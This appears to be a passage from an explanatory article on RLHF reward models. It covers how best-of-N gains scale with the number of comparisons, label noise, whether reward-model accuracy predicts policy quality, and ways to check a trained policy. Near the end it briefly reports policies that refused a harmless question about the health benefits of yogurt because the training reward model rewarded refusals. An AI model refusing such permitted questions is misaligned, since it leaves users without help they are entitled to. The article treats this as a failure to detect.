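Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated annotator. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its answers. They then applied best-of-N selection to 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each, and recorded the highest gain across all values of N.

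For the smallest reward model and noise-free labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M, 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than √log M, at 95.4 per cent against 95.1. The fit with √log M was statistically significantly better than the fit with log M only for the two larger reward models with noise-free labels. Returns clearly diminish on a logarithmic scale, but ten dataset sizes are too few to show whether the square root belongs in the formula.

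The choice between the square-root law and the plain logarithm affects forecasts. Under the square-root law, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons gains about as much as going from 300,000 to a billion. Under the plain logarithm, the second step gains about 30 per cent more than the first.

The theory also explains less of the experiment than the fit suggests. None of the replies to the test prompts had appeared in a comparison, and in the simplified model a learner gains nothing by choosing among such replies. The real reward models did gain, because they used features shared by old and new replies, which the simplified model represents only through one number, p. Support for the law therefore has to come more from the measurements than from the proof.

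They also reflect the effect of adding prompts, not just comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 pairs, and the researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Someone who collects one comparison on each of 300,000 prompts may see a different curve, and the result of Hou and colleagues suggests it would be better.

### How far to optimise

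The formula implies that the divergence budget K should grow like log(pM). While K is below log(pM), the budget is the tighter limit and optimising harder helps, but above that point the data are the limit. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies raising K by only about 0.7.

The rule is easier to use for best-of-N. Setting log N − 1 equal to log(pM) makes N proportional to M, while the weaker limit that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable makes N proportional to √M. Nobody knows p for a real task, so a developer can't use the rule to choose the first value of N, but it can help to adjust N as M grows. If fresh judgements show that utility peaks at N = 100 with 10,000 comparisons, a developer with 40,000 might look for the peak between 200 and 400.

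These values don't transfer to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverges much further from the initial model than best-of-N does for the same improvement, so a developer has to find the peak for reinforcement learning separately.

The simplified model cannot explain why utility eventually falls. Its reward model gives each reply the average utility that the comparisons imply, so optimising harder eventually stops raising the expected gain but never lowers it. The falls that Gao and colleagues measured must come from reward models that are confidently wrong about some replies, and the formula doesn't give the number of comparisons needed to correct them.

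### The thousandfold extrapolation

The thousandfold saving that Asghari and colleagues project at a million answers rests on fitting the win rate after n answers with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b differ between methods. The share of losses falls by the same factor with every doubling of n, and a larger b means a faster fall.

Setting the two methods' win rates equal shows that the new method's saving scales as n^(b_new/b_old − 1), so it changes with the amount of data unless the two values of b are equal. Going from the measured tenfold saving at 20,000 answers to a thousandfold saving at a million requires a ratio b_new/b_old of about 2.2. With a ratio of 1.8, the saving at a million would be about 230-fold, and with equal values it would stay tenfold. The thousandfold figure therefore depends on the ratio of two fitted slopes. It also requires extending the offline curve from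 200,000 answers to a billion, 5,000 times beyond the data.

The two studies measure improvement on different scales, one as a win rate that approaches 1 as a power of n and the other as a gain that grows as √log M. These results are compatible if reply quality follows a bell curve. If a policy's replies lie G standard deviations above the original policy's average, a random original reply beats them with a probability of roughly exp(−G²/2). When G grows as √log M, that probability falls as a power of M, apart from a slowly changing factor.

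The studies differ more in what they let the learner do. Aouad and colleagues assume that pairs are chosen without knowledge of the utilities, whereas in the Google DeepMind experiment both the policy and the choice of pairs improved as answers arrived. The law from Aouad and colleagues therefore doesn't refute the projected saving. But both studies used a simulated annotator, and neither tested its curve on new human answers. People overlook differences and change their minds, so a curve for human answers could flatten earlier than either formula predicts.

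### Drawing a learning curve

A developer can measure how quickly accuracy improves with more comparisons on their own data, rather than trust a general law. They can train the reward model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the comparisons, test each version on the same held-out pairs, and plot accuracy against the number of comparisons on a logarithmic axis. A model that gains one point with every doubling forms a straight line on this axis, but on an ordinary axis it looks as if it has stopped improving, because each further point takes twice as many comparisons as the one before. The developer can then decide whether another point is worth spending as much again as all the data so far has cost.

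The held-out pairs should come from prompts that aren't in the training data, and there must be enough of them to detect a small improvement. Suppose doubling the training data changes whether the model chooses correctly on 10 per cent of pairs, for a net improvement of 1.1 percentage points. It would take about 3,300 held-out pairs for that improvement to be twice its standard error. A few hundred would be too few to distinguish a curve rising at that rate from a flat one.

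*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites an estimate that doubling one dataset raised accuracy by 1.1 per cent, up to about 65,000 examples. The paper also tested four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples, and for most of them, more data didn't improve performance on most tasks. In one test, 10,000 examples from the SafeRLHF dataset did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

If the curve is flat, more of the same data won't help, but the reward model may still not be good enough. Improving it may take other prompts, more careful annotators or a better base model. A curve that is flat at the very start is weaker evidence that more data won't help, since the reward models of Gao and colleagues learned almost nothing from their first 2,000 comparisons and then improved.

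### Reading held-out accuracy

A reward model that matches 70 per cent of the labels can be poor or nearly perfect, depending on how consistent the labels are. In Aouad and colleagues' noisy experiment, 33.6 per cent of the labels differed from the annotator's true preference, so a perfect reward model would have matched only 66.4 per cent of them.

If each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the model's mistakes, a model with observed accuracy A ranks a share

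(A − e)/(1 − 2e)

of the pairs correctly. In the report-comparison study mentioned earlier, e is about 0.173. A reward model that matches a single expert on 70 per cent of such pairs then agrees with the majority view on about 81 per cent. The correction is rough, because models and people tend to fail on the same close pairs. It is still better to divide the test pairs by how strongly annotators agreed and to look at each group. Errors on pairs where everyone agreed are the ones that more or better comparisons should be able to remove.

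### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

Accuracy on a fixed test is useful to a developer only if it predicts how well the reward model performs in use. It predicts performance in best-of-N selection fairly well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer among four. When 113 reward models chose among 16 replies on seven other benchmarks, the correlation between their test scores and the quality of the chosen replies was 0.87.

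In reinforcement learning, by contrast, test scores separated only the low scorers from the rest of the 17 reward models. Those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as the reward model and the policy came from the same base model and had trained on similar prompts. Without that match, policies were much worse, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a successful reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

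Later studies also found weak links. For *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the true gain with another reward model. The correlation between accuracy and gain was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 for reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose, and 0.95 for a score that also checked the reasoning. The accuracies in that study ranged only from 73 to 76 per cent, which would weaken almost any correlation. Accuracy varied far more among the 113 models in the best-of-N test.

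*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a test built from individual users' preferences predicts policy quality better than other benchmarks, for both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. The choice of test pairs evidently matters, as well as how many a model gets right.

### Why an accurate reward model can train a bad policy

Suppose a reward model ranks replies perfectly, except that it puts the worst 1 per cent at the top. It misranks only about 2 per cent of random pairs. Best-of-10 selection picks one of the bad replies about 10 per cent of the time, and its choice beats a random reply 82 per cent of the time. Best-of-100 picks a bad one 63 per cent of the time, and its win rate drops to 37 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected with no selection.

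In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that best-of-N achieves the best possible order of win rate if the reward model misranks few pairs of the original policy's replies and N is well chosen. If N is too large, best-of-N can still over-optimise. They also show that a low share of misranked pairs doesn't ensure high average utility.

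An error that lowers a reward model's accuracy score can improve the result of reinforcement learning, because training raises the probability of common replies faster than that of rare ones. Shang and colleagues give an example with one excellent reply worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and bad ones worth −1. If the mediocre reply is much more common at the start, training on the true utilities first favors that reply and then stalls. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre reply −1 leads the policy to the excellent one sooner.

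Shang and colleagues adjust the accuracy score so that it doesn't penalize a misranked pair when the worse reply still scores below the policy's current average, since training won't make that reply more likely. The adjusted score usually predicted the gain better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation remained below 0.4. They conclude that reliable evaluation may need more than adjustments to accuracy.

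### Checking the policy itself

During training, the reward model scores only the current policy's replies to the training prompts. For this reason, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on other prompts and other models' replies may be misleading. A developer can sample pairs of replies from the trained policy, have people compare them and compute the reward model's accuracy on those pairs. It will probably be lower than before, partly because the replies in each pair are closer in quality, so it should be judged against how well annotators agree on the same pairs. If annotators agree with each other but the reward model disagrees with them, the next batch of comparisons should use replies from the current policy.

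A rising reward is no evidence that the policy is improving. Scoring the policy with a second reward model, kept out of training, is an easy way to spot problems. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies that, when told to put harmlessness first, refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded such refusals, while the held-out one penalised them. This check works only when the two models have different faults, and reward models trained on the same comparisons may well share the same faults.

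People's judgements of the policy remain the most direct test, and they needn't be expensive. If people prefer the new version of a policy to the previous one 55 per cent of the time, there is a 95 per cent chance that most of about 270 comparisons will favour the new one. A developer can run this test at several points in training and keep the version from before the preference reverses. To check whether fewer training comparisons would have been enough, the developer can retrain the reward model and policy on half of them. If people can't tell the two resulting policies apart, the second half of the data added little.
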